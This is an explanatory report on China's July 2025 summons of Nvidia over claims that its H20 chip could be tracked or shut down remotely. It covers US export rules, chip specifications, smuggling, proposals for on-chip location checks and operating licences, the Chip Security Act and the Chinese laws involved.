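# China's 2025 Accusation That Nvidia's H20 Chip Could Be Tracked and Shut Down Remotely

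## The H20 chip and the export rules that produced it

The H20 is an AI chip for data centres. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, designed it for customers in China and cut its computing power to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, cybersecurity and data, summoned Nvidia to explain claims that outsiders could track an H20 or switch it off remotely. Nvidia denied that they could. American lawmakers had already proposed requiring location checks in exported AI chips, so the dispute is also early evidence of whether the countries that buy such chips will tolerate controls inside them.

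### What a data-centre AI chip does

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. A data-centre chip multiplies those weights by other numbers that stand for text, images or code. How fast it can do this depends largely on its computing power and its memory bandwidth. Engineers measure computing power in trillions of operations per second (teraflops, or TFLOPS). Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read numbers from the memory beside it, which matters because the chip must fetch each weight before multiplying it.

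Whether computing power or memory bandwidth matters more depends on the job. Training a model, which sets its weights, involves running huge amounts of text through it in parallel and mostly takes computing power. Running a finished model, called inference, has two stages. The chip first reads the user's whole prompt at once, which also mostly takes computing power. It then writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it has to read the weights from memory again for every token, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. The rule that shaped the H20 limited computing power but not memory bandwidth.

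### Two rules and two cut-down chips

The US government introduced broad controls on AI chip exports to China on 7 October 2022, on national-security grounds. In ChinaTalk's August 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY POD*, the historian Chris Miller gave the basic reasoning that advanced AI takes a great deal of advanced computing and only a few companies make the chips. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, expressing concern about models that would serve the Chinese military and censor the Chinese public.

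The 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded thresholds for both total processing power and the speed of the links between chips, according to Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee. Nvidia's best chip at the time, the H100, exceeded both. Nvidia then made the H800, which had the same computing power for AI work but slower links (400 gigabytes per second instead of 900). The H800 stayed on the Chinese market for nearly seven months before the US blocked it, according to *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

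The replacement rule of October 2023 dropped link speed and scored chips on arithmetic alone. The score, "total processing performance", is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A second measure, "performance density", is the score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, and is meant to prevent companies from selling several small chips in place of one big one. The controls covered any chip with a score of at least 4,800, whatever its density. They also covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

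The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832. The H20 performs 296 trillion and scores 2,368. Both chips use the same die, which has an area of 814 square millimetres according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Dividing the scores by that area gives densities of 19.4 and 2.9, which match the figures in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). The H20 fell 32 points below one limit and 0.3 below the other. Nvidia had samples ready within weeks of the rule. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described the company as "perfectly straddling the line".

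The formula does not include memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 six stacks of high-bandwidth memory where the H100 has five. The H20 has far less computing power than the H100 but somewhat better memory.

| | H100 (SXM version) | H20 (96 GB version) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, 8-bit numbers | 1,979 TFLOPS | 296 TFLOPS |
| Computing power, 16-bit numbers | 989 TFLOPS | 148 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
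| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Link between chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Power draw | up to 700 W | 400 W |

The figures in the H100 column come from Nvidia's specifications. The computing figures are halved because Nvidia lists them for a special case, models with many zeros among their weights, that doubles the count. The H20's power draw comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The other H20 figures come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a report by engineers who run large H20 clusters at the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group.

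### Why Chinese companies wanted it

Buyers queued for the H20 even though it has only 15% of the H100's computing power, and Liu (2026) shows why in *Think Before You Grid-Search*. Dividing a chip's computing power by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can perform in the time it takes to read one byte, which is about 590 for the H100 and 74 for the H20. Liu finds that a large DeepSeek-type model writing answers to 64 users at once needs only about 11 operations per byte. Both chips therefore have more computing power than this job needs, and the H20 mainly lacks capacity that would have sat idle. Liu calculates that an H20 using 80% of its memory bandwidth for this job uses 12% of its computing power.

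The H20 has 1.19 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so it is faster when memory is the limit. Patel and colleagues and the Institute for Progress both put the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, which nearly matches the difference in bandwidth. People quoting this figure often leave out that it applies to the stage when the model writes its response. When the chip reads a long prompt or serves very many users at once, arithmetic becomes the limit again and the H20 falls behind. Zhang and colleagues could not use some large-batch techniques in live service because the H20 was too slow to meet their targets for response time.

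Liu's numbers are calculations from data sheets, but measurements support the same conclusion. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running a model of 1.6 trillion weights on a server with eight H20s of a later version, each with 141 GB of memory. With a single user, it produced up to 271 tokens a second, compared with a reported 384 for the B300, a chip two years newer with roughly 45 times the peak computing power. The gap would be wider on a busy server, because a single user is the case most favourable to the H20. The H20 was still in wide use in August 2026, a year after the CAC's summons.

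Software was another reason Chinese firms kept buying the H20. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a company that has built its systems on CUDA must rework them to switch to another maker's chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said on ChinaTalk that chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, also overheated and came with weaker software. The Chinese technology columnist Wang Xinxi, cited by Asia Times, said Huawei's Ascend 910B had already passed the H20 in computing power and that Chinese firms kept buying the H20 only for its bandwidth and for CUDA.

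Heim thought quantity mattered more than any of this. US officials estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia had sold around a million H20s in 2024.

### The ban of April 2025 and its reversal

Demand rose further in early 2025, as Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's cheap and capable models. The Institute for Progress counted orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. In March the server maker H3C warned customers that its H20 stock was almost gone, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*.

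By this time the case for treating inference as harmless had weakened. Developers were using inference to generate training data, and newer "reasoning" models produced long chains of tokens before answering, a task the H20 does well. The Institute for Progress argued that the orders were probably already illegal, since a separate US rule forbade exports of such chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. To stay below that rule's threshold, the three buyers would have had to spread their chips over some 500 data centres, with fewer than about 2,700 in each. The institute was reasoning from the size of the order, and it conceded that an innocent explanation was possible in theory. It also pointed to Tencent, which by its own reports may have trained a large model on H20s.

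The US government acted on the same concern on 9 April 2025, when it told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China would need a licence. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the official reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link bandwidth, so officials were now controlling the property that the 2023 formula had left out. They imposed the requirement by letter to the company, which is much quicker than writing a new regulation.

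Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. In its results that May, Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

The ban lasted three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that US officials had assured it of licences, and the Trump administration described the resumption of sales as part of its negotiations over rare-earth magnets, whose export Beijing had restricted. The H20 was now a bargaining counter as well as a security concern. Moolenaar and leading Senate Democrats objected that the chip would give China abilities it could not get from its own suppliers. Nvidia answered that Chinese developers who could not buy its chips would move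 to Huawei and take their software with them.

Nvidia at first planned to sell only from its stock of 600,000 to 700,000 chips. In late July it ordered 300,000 more from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, because Chinese demand was strong. Reuters reported the order on 29 July, citing two unnamed sources, in a story that The Standard ran as *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*. The stock and the order together came to roughly a year's sales at the 2024 rate. Two of Reuters' sources said the US Commerce Department had not yet issued any licences. The CAC summoned Nvidia two days after the story appeared.

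### Smuggling and the idea of checks inside the chip

The H20 was the chip that China could buy openly. More powerful chips also reached China, usually through a third country. A company there buys the chips, apparently for its own use, and then sends them on to China, sometimes through other middlemen or under false labels. The US seller may never learn where they went.

Nobody knows the volume precisely. TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), a summary of an interview with the think tank's Tim Fist, gives an estimate of 100,000 controlled chips for 2024. The evidence that the trade exists is firmer. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) cites federal prosecutions, including one in which US authorities stopped shipments of ten supercomputers containing H100s and of 50 separate H200s, the H100's successor. The Standard also noted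 a boom in China in repairs to Nvidia chips that no one could legally have exported there.

Location checks are a response to this. If a chip could report which country it was in, an exporter or a government could notice when a batch sold to one country turned up in another. The Institute for Progress recommended such a feature in April 2025, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress the next month, would make it compulsory. Nvidia sold the H20 to China with the US government's knowledge, so a check that reported "China" would have revealed nothing. A country-level check also wouldn't have shown whether a buyer had put too many H20s in one building, which was the worry behind the April ban.

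A check of this kind would rely on the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. A chip normally accepts new firmware only if the chip's maker has signed it, meaning attached cryptographic proof of its origin. The check would also rely on attestation, in which a chip sends a remote computer cryptographic proof of its identity and of the firmware it is running. Customers can already use attestation to confirm that a rented server is genuine before trusting it with confidential data.

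A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's normal security that gives someone other than the owner access or control. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable the device, and it need not be hidden. Some American car lenders, for example, openly install one so that they can stop a car from starting if the buyer misses payments. A chip could have a location check without a kill switch, and a kill switch that its maker fully documents is not a backdoor.

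## American proposals to build controls into AI chips, 2024 to July 2025

Between January 2024 and July 2025, American researchers, members of Congress and finally the White House publicly proposed building export controls into AI chips. Most proposals involved a location check, a licence that a chip would need to keep working, or both. When the CAC summoned Nvidia, no American law required either, and neither was in broad use on exported chips.

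### The CNAS report of January 2024

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out the idea at length in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argued that export controls had to be very broad to work, but that broad controls hurt American chip companies and encouraged other countries to do without American parts. Smugglers were evading the controls anyway. If chips could enforce some of the rules themselves, officials could target particular users and uses and leave other trade alone.

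Aarne and colleagues wanted chips to have two functions, verification and an operating licence. Verification would let users prove facts about a chip's work, such as how much computation had gone into training a model, without handing over any data. The operating licence would tie the chip's operation to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed from time to time. They meant the licence for cases where the owner had obtained the chip illegally or refused a legally required verification.

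"Secure, Governable Chips" said that much of the technology needed for on-chip controls was "already widely deployed on various chips, including cutting-edge AI chips", a claim that Chinese state media later used against the H20. The paper cited iPhones, which refuse to install unauthorised apps; Google's data centres, where the company checks remotely that nobody has compromised its chips; and online games, many of which use a security device in the player's computer to prevent cheating. These examples show that hardware can hold a secret key and prove what software it is running, but none involves a chip that reports which country it is in or needs a government's permission to run.

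Aarne and colleagues acknowledged that current AI chips had some components of their design, "but not all". They wanted every high-end chip to have a hardened security module, a protected circuit that would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, that licence was valid. They estimated that leading companies would need at least 18 months, and perhaps four years, to make the hardware secure enough. Nvidia's engineers cannot have been following this plan when they designed the H20, because the company had samples of the chip in late 2023, before the report came out.

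They also suggested that an early version of the operating licence could be introduced more quickly, as a firmware update for chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Firmware can change after a chip has left the factory, so a buyer could not rule out such a control just by inspecting the circuits.

Companies design commercial security features to keep out remote attackers and careless users, and rarely to resist a well-funded opponent with physical access to the chip, as a buyer of smuggled chips would have. Aarne and colleagues therefore proposed starting with chips that show signs of tampering, backed by occasional physical inspections, and moving later to chips that can withstand it. They recommended a public prize for finding security flaws in existing chips. They also said that in some settings, such as exports to China, officials should not rely on the mechanisms until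 after extensive testing.

To encourage companies to build in the controls, they proposed "advance export market commitments". The Commerce Department would promise a chipmaker access to certain foreign markets if it built a specified set of security features. The department could, for example, promise to relax its policy of normally refusing licences for China when the customer was lower-risk. Chinese buyers were supposed to benefit too, by getting chips they could not otherwise have bought.

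One passage near the end of the summary may have undercut that offer more than any other. Aarne and colleagues wrote that once the government had made the features compulsory, "they need not be used immediately", and that having them in place would allow a quick response to new threats. This is sensible if you trust the government, but a Chinese buyer could fairly read it as a plan to install the controls first and decide later how to use them.

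They also wrote that none of this required secret monitoring or insecure "back doors". They were right about backdoors, since they wanted the mechanisms documented and open to testing. But an operating licence is still a kill switch, whatever its purpose. Much of the later argument between Washington, Nvidia and Beijing conflated backdoors with kill switches.

### How an operating licence works

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a technical design that appeared some weeks after the summons, describes how a chip gets permission to keep running. A security circuit on the chip generates a nonce, a number used only once. The nonce goes to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to produce a licence for that nonce and sends the licence back. The circuit checks that the licence is genuine and matches the nonce, then lets the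 chip run for another period. Because each nonce is new, an owner cannot reuse an old licence or use one issued for another chip.

In this scheme, the chip stops by default when its licence runs out, without anyone sending an "off" signal. The design works this way because there is no reliable way to send such a signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. Disconnecting a chip from the internet would protect it from a remote command, but the chip would still stop when its licence expired.

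Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, described a simpler version in a talk on 31 May, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025). The chip's owner would renew a licence about every six months. Each time the chip started up, it would check the licence against a clock that the owner could not alter, and it would not start if the licence had expired. The chip would not need to be online between renewals, but a smuggled chip could keep working for up to six months after the authorities noticed it was missing.

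The scheme works only if the chip always runs the firmware that makes the check. Foster read Nvidia's public manuals and found them unclear on whether a debugging mode could bypass secure boot, which makes a chip start only with approved firmware. He said exported chips must not have such a mode and would also need protection against "rollback", in which an owner reinstalls older firmware that lacks the check. He thought all of this was workable but still had to be done.

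Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, quoted Fist on a use unrelated to smuggling, in which a developer could deploy a model only after it had scored well enough on a safety test. Foster had similar hopes, and said that licences would give international conferences on AI safety something real to negotiate. Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips run, and Foster did not think other democracies would accept Donald Trump as the only person to decide. He suggested splitting the key among six countries so that any four could issue a licence together. China was not going to be one of the six; Foster named it, with Russia and Iran, among the countries the technology had to be kept from.

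### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

A location check only has to find a chip's approximate location. The usual proposal comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They preferred to estimate the location from how long a message takes to travel. They rejected GPS because researchers had faked its signals with about $200 of equipment, and because the signals often do not reach the inside of a data centre.

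The method needs a landmark server, a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge (a fresh random number) and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that no other chip has and sends back the signed challenge. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock to get the round-trip time. It also checks the signature against its record for that chip to confirm that the reply came from it.

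No signal travels faster than light, and light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the speed of the signal, the chip's distance *d* from the server has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *v* · *t* / 2

The division by two accounts for the message's trip out and back. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds (ms), the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It may well be much closer, because the chip needs time to sign its reply and cables seldom run straight.

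Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Singapore, where there is a landmark server. A chip in a Singapore data centre might reply in 2 ms, which puts it within 200 km. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so any reply in less than about 19 ms rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. If the buyer has sent the chip on to Shanghai, some 3,800 km away, the reply would take 38 ms even over a perfectly straight fibre. Over ordinary internet routes it might take 70 ms, and the server would calculate that the chip was within 7,000 km.

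That circle includes Shanghai, Singapore, India and Japan. The slow reply doesn't confirm that the chip is in Singapore, so an official has a reason to ask the buyer about it, but it doesn't show that the chip is in China either. Brass and Aarne worked through a similar case with a server in Osaka, using one-way times, which give the same result without the division by two. They calculated that a chip in Tokyo was at most 933 km from Osaka, which ruled out China. For a chip in Shanghai, the maximum was 4,848 km, so China remained possible.

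A chip that is where it should be can also fail this test. Brass and Aarne found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms round trip, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a reply that slow shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km, a range that covers the whole Earth. The test is useful only if a server with a good connection is nearby. An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends taking the fastest of about 20 replies and flagging a chip only after it has looked suspicious for hours or days.

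### What a cheat can and cannot do

The owner of the chip in Shanghai can easily slow its replies by holding them back or sending them by a roundabout route, but this increases the possible distance and makes the chip look more suspicious. The owner needs a faster reply, which software can't provide. Using a computer in Singapore to impersonate the chip doesn't help either, because that computer must forward the challenge to Shanghai for signing and wait for the answer.

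The owner could lease a private line to avoid the public internet's detours. Brass and Aarne worried about this, and put the price of one strand of unused fibre at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. But a private line can only remove the delay those detours add. In the Singapore example, it would cut the reply time from 70 ms towards 38 ms, which is still far too slow to pass.

A radio or satellite link could in principle be faster than fibre, because radio waves travel at nearly 300,000 km a second. A cautious official could use that speed in the formula, so that no one could cheat with a faster link. Brass and Aarne experimented with real timings and thought this stricter rule would often fail to clear honest chips, perhaps more than half the time. It would make little difference to a chip a few streets from its server. Telling which side of a border a chip is on is a harder problem. Kaliningrad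 in Russia is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, a difference of one millisecond, which ordinary network delays could easily hide.

The one-sided guarantee applies only to the upper limit on distance. Some systems also estimate the chip's actual position from several servers' timings, and a cheater can shift that estimate by delaying some replies more than others. Brass and Aarne cite experiments from 2010 in which attackers moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another study, attackers who controlled a third of the servers shifted the result by about 700 km. Brass and Aarne therefore favored asking, in the near term, the narrower question of whether a chip could be in a forbidden country.

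The location check depends on the key staying inside the chip. The server times whichever device signs the challenge, so if someone copied the key from a chip in Shanghai to a computer in Singapore, that computer would reply in 2 ms and pass. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's documents place the key on the chip itself, where it would be very hard to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel write that an opponent with physical access might extract such keys, and propose recognising a chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead. In small tests, their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy.

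The check also needs the owner's help, which makes it a poor tool for secret tracking. Most AI chips do not connect to the internet by themselves, and according to the design note, an ordinary processor in the same server would have to pass the messages along. Firewalls normally block such messages, so the owner would have to let them through. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the timings would disclose nothing about the customer's work, "not even where exactly the chip is". Brass and Aarne described the method as a way for owners to make claims that others could check.

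They also wrote that a regulator that could not confirm a chip's location might slow the chip down or lock it remotely, once chips had that capability. The design note includes the same idea, on the condition that officials first establish that the location check is accurate. People who proposed location checks often had a kill switch in mind as the next step, so a reader in Beijing could find the two ideas linked in the American proposals themselves.

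### What existed by May 2025

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025) reported Foster's view that the technology for tracking chips after sale was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already had much of it built in. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracked the locations of its own AI chips across its data centres.

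The chips could sign a challenge, but someone still had to set up the landmark servers and write the firmware that would answer them. Petrie, who had worked on firmware at Intel, didn't think the firmware would be "that much work". Brass and Aarne thought several dozen servers would be enough to catch smuggling, and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. According to AI Frontiers, it had also recently acknowledged that it would be feasible to develop a system for transmitting limited data, including a chip's location. The two statements are compatible, because Nvidia could be able to build such a system without having done so.

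Foster's second aim, to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, was further off. Reuters noted that this would be technically harder than checking locations, and Foster told the news agency only that it was time to ask chipmakers how they would do it.

The US government had also begun to encourage location checks without ordering anyone to build them into chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an export authorisation that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, offered to approved data-centre operators abroad. Applicants had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the country they were meant for, and BIS named delay-based verification as one possible method. The authorisation was part of a Biden-era system of country tiers that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025.

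### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A bipartisan group of eight House members followed on 15 May with an almost identical bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced and Foster helped lead. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), Foster said, "I know that we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands.

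Under the bill's firmest provision, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to require that every covered chip have a location verification mechanism before export. The bill required only that the techniques be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law took effect, without naming a method. Its definition of a security mechanism included software, firmware, hardware and physical measures.

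A company with an export licence would also have to tell BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the licence specified, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. Tampering would include faking the chip's location. The Secretary could keep a record of where each chip was and who was using it.

Ten days before the House bill appeared, Foster had told Reuters that he wanted rules on both location and start-up. The bill made only the location rules compulsory. For everything else, it ordered an assessment within a year, which Foster described in his talk as "a study but not a mandate". The assessment had to cover ways to prevent tampering, ways to verify a chip's workload, "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and whether any of these would introduce new weaknesses.

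Foster's description was accurate but incomplete, because the bill required more than a study. If the Secretary judged any of the additional mechanisms appropriate, the Secretary would have to require them on exported chips within two years of completing the assessment, without another vote in Congress. The Secretary could choose them for purposes as broad as achieving "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary considered appropriate.

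Neither bill as introduced contains the words "kill switch," but American critics thought that the passage about modifying functionality covered one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interprets the passage as allowing reduced performance or a kill switch. This is a fair reading, since switching a chip off modifies what it does, although the passage applied only to illegally acquired chips.

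The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a later draft meant to replace the House text, is dated 15 July 2025. It added a clause stating that nothing in the Act directed the Secretary to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area.) Supporters often quote this clause when they say that the bill forbids kill switches. The draft also extended the deadline for location verification from 180 days to a year and accepted on-site audits as an alternative to electronic checks. The House's copy appears to date from late August, so Chinese officials had probably seen only the May text when they summoned Nvidia.

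Even the later wording is weaker than its supporters suggest. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause in the July draft only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require a kill switch. It does not stop the Commerce Department from asking for one under its other powers, or a company from building one voluntarily. The clause might reassure an American company, but a foreign government that distrusted the Commerce Department would have less reason to be reassured.

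The bill covered chips by their export classification, mainly entry 3A090, and the H20 stays just below the October 2023 thresholds in that entry. Unless officials changed the classification, the bill's location requirement would probably not have applied to the H20. It would have applied to more powerful chips exported to other countries, where smugglers might buy them.

### Objections in the United States and the White House plan

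Critics compared location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal to build into communications equipment a way for officials to read encrypted messages. Supporters replied, as AI Frontiers reported, that iPhones can already report their location and be disabled remotely if stolen. The technology is comparable, but an iPhone's owner controls the lock, whereas a chip's buyer would have to accept that a foreign company or government could lock the chip.

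Cotton presented the bill as good for exports. In his office's press release, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*, he said that better security would let the US "continue to expand access to U.S. technology". The release named "Communist China" as the adversary. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, raises the question of whether built-in controls would preserve the world's trust in American technology or erode it.

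The White House took up the idea in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025. The plan directed the Commerce Department, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council to work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" to make sure the chips were not in "countries of concern" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement*, 2025).

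The word "explore" did not commit anyone to act, and the passage did not mention switching chips off. But "existing" implied that some advanced chips already had features for verifying their location. Foster had been saying much the same since May, meaning that the chips already had the necessary parts. The White House did not explain what it meant. Eight days after the passage appeared, the CAC summoned Nvidia.

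## The summons of 31 July 2025

The CAC announced the summons in a four-sentence statement on its website. From the first day, readers disagreed about whether the regulator had accused Nvidia of building a backdoor or had only asked whether there was one. *CX Briefing* (2025), from the Chinese business news group Caixin, said that the CAC had "asserted" that the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability. The English version from the state news agency Xinhua, *China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025), did not use the word "backdoor".

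### What the CAC wrote

The CAC began by writing that Nvidia's computing chips had recently been "exposed for having serious security issues", as translated in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), an article from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The CAC did not say who had exposed the issues or what they were, and it mentioned the H20 only in the last sentence. Xinhua's English wording, that the chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks", presented the problem as a claim rather than as established, as the Chinese text had.

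In the second sentence, the CAC pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have "tracking and location" functions. This was accurate, although the Chip Security Act would probably not have covered the H20. The lawmakers' demand is weak evidence about chips already in China, because Cotton and Foster would have had less need for a law requiring location tracking if the H20 had already been reporting its location to Washington.

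In its third and most serious sentence, the CAC said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" were already mature. It did not name the experts. The German technology site heise online, in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), knew of no confirmation of the claim and could not tell who the experts were. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN gave a hint about their identity in *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), which follows the claim with Foster's view that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips.

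Foster fits only half of the description, since he had said that tracking was ready but that remote shutdown still had to be worked out. The 2024 CNAS report by Aarne and colleagues, which mentions widely deployed technology, is another possible source. Neither Foster nor Aarne and colleagues said that Nvidia had a working remote shutdown.

The CAC cited experts as saying that the tracking and shutdown technologies were mature, which does not mean that the H20 contained them. Some news reports went further than the CAC. Caixin described the technologies as built into the H20, and TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* reported that the experts had said Nvidia's chips "already incorporate" them.

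In the last sentence, the CAC told Nvidia to explain "the security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold to China and to submit supporting materials. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and manufacturers usually leave one by accident, whereas a backdoor is normally deliberate. The CAC's phrase can mean that the H20 has backdoors or that it might have them, so Caixin's reading had some basis. Four days later, the China Daily editorial *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025) interpreted the demand as one for materials proving that the H20 posed no threat to users' data.

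The CAC's statement did not name a vulnerability, a test or an incident. A report of a security flaw normally identifies the affected product and describes how to reproduce the problem, so that the manufacturer can check it. The CAC gave Nvidia no such report in public, though officials may have told the company more in private. All the evidence the CAC cited came from the United States. Geopolitechs thought the case differed from earlier ones because the regulator's main reason for stepping in was a policy that Washington was still preparing.

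### The legal basis and the possible fines

The CAC cited three laws but gave no article numbers. Geopolitechs identifies the provisions that allow a summons:

| Law | Article | What officials must have found | Whom they may summon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | 56 | A significant security risk in a network, or a security incident | The head of the company operating the network |
| Data Security Law | 44 | A significant security risk in data processing | The organisation or person concerned |
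| Personal Information Protection Law | 64 | A significant risk in the processing of personal information, or a security incident | The head of the company processing it, which officials may instead order to have an outside audit |

These provisions fit Nvidia only loosely. They are mainly about companies that run networks or handle data, which here were the Chinese companies that had bought the H20s. The provisions also require officials to find a significant risk before summoning anyone, and the only public evidence of one that the CAC offered was statements made in the United States.

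Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law fits a chipmaker better, because it covers companies that fail to deal promptly with security defects in their products or to tell users and the authorities about them. As the law stood in July 2025, officials would first warn the company and order it to fix the problem. If the company refused, or if harm resulted, they could fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan and the managers responsible 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

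The maximum fine for the company was about $70,000. Asia Times valued Nvidia's July order of 300,000 H20s at about $3.6 billion, or $12,000 a chip, so the largest fine would have equalled the price of about six chips. Penalties under these laws are often well below the maximum. The law firm Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) lists three enforcement actions that the Chengdu branch of the CAC announced the day before the summons. The largest penalty was a fine of 150,000 yuan for an internet company with a weak database password and generally poor data security.

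The summons, *yuetan* in Chinese, is not usually considered a penalty. Chen (2025) explains in *For Nvidia* that it also does not mean an investigation has begun or will follow. He gives the example of the American retailer Walmart, which Chinese officials summoned in March 2025 without taking further action. The fines were therefore a minor concern for Nvidia compared with a formal cybersecurity review, which could drive away customers.

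### From a summons to a cybersecurity review

A Chinese cybersecurity review starts either when a company applies for one, as large online platforms must before listing abroad, or when the government opens one, which was the risk for Nvidia. Thirteen ministries and agencies, including the Ministry of State Security, take part in the review system. If one of them believes that a product affects or may affect national security, the Cybersecurity Review Office asks the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission for approval and then opens the review. If the product fails, operators of critical infrastructure can no longer buy it. According to Geopolitechs, these operators are mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises.

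Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had already failed such a review in 2023. The CAC announced the review on 31 March, saying it wanted to protect the supply chain of critical infrastructure and prevent risks from possible flaws in Micron's products, and ruled against the company on 21 May. Some infrastructure operators had to stop dealing with Micron and remove its chips from their supply chains. Companies outside the ban also became very cautious, and Micron's revenue in China fell significantly. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, raised the case directly with the Chinese government.

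The indirect effect would probably have mattered even more for the H20. Its largest known buyers, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, are private companies, so a ban aimed mainly at the state sector might not have applied to much of their business. But they would still have had to consider whether officials would later object to the chips or the supply might stop.
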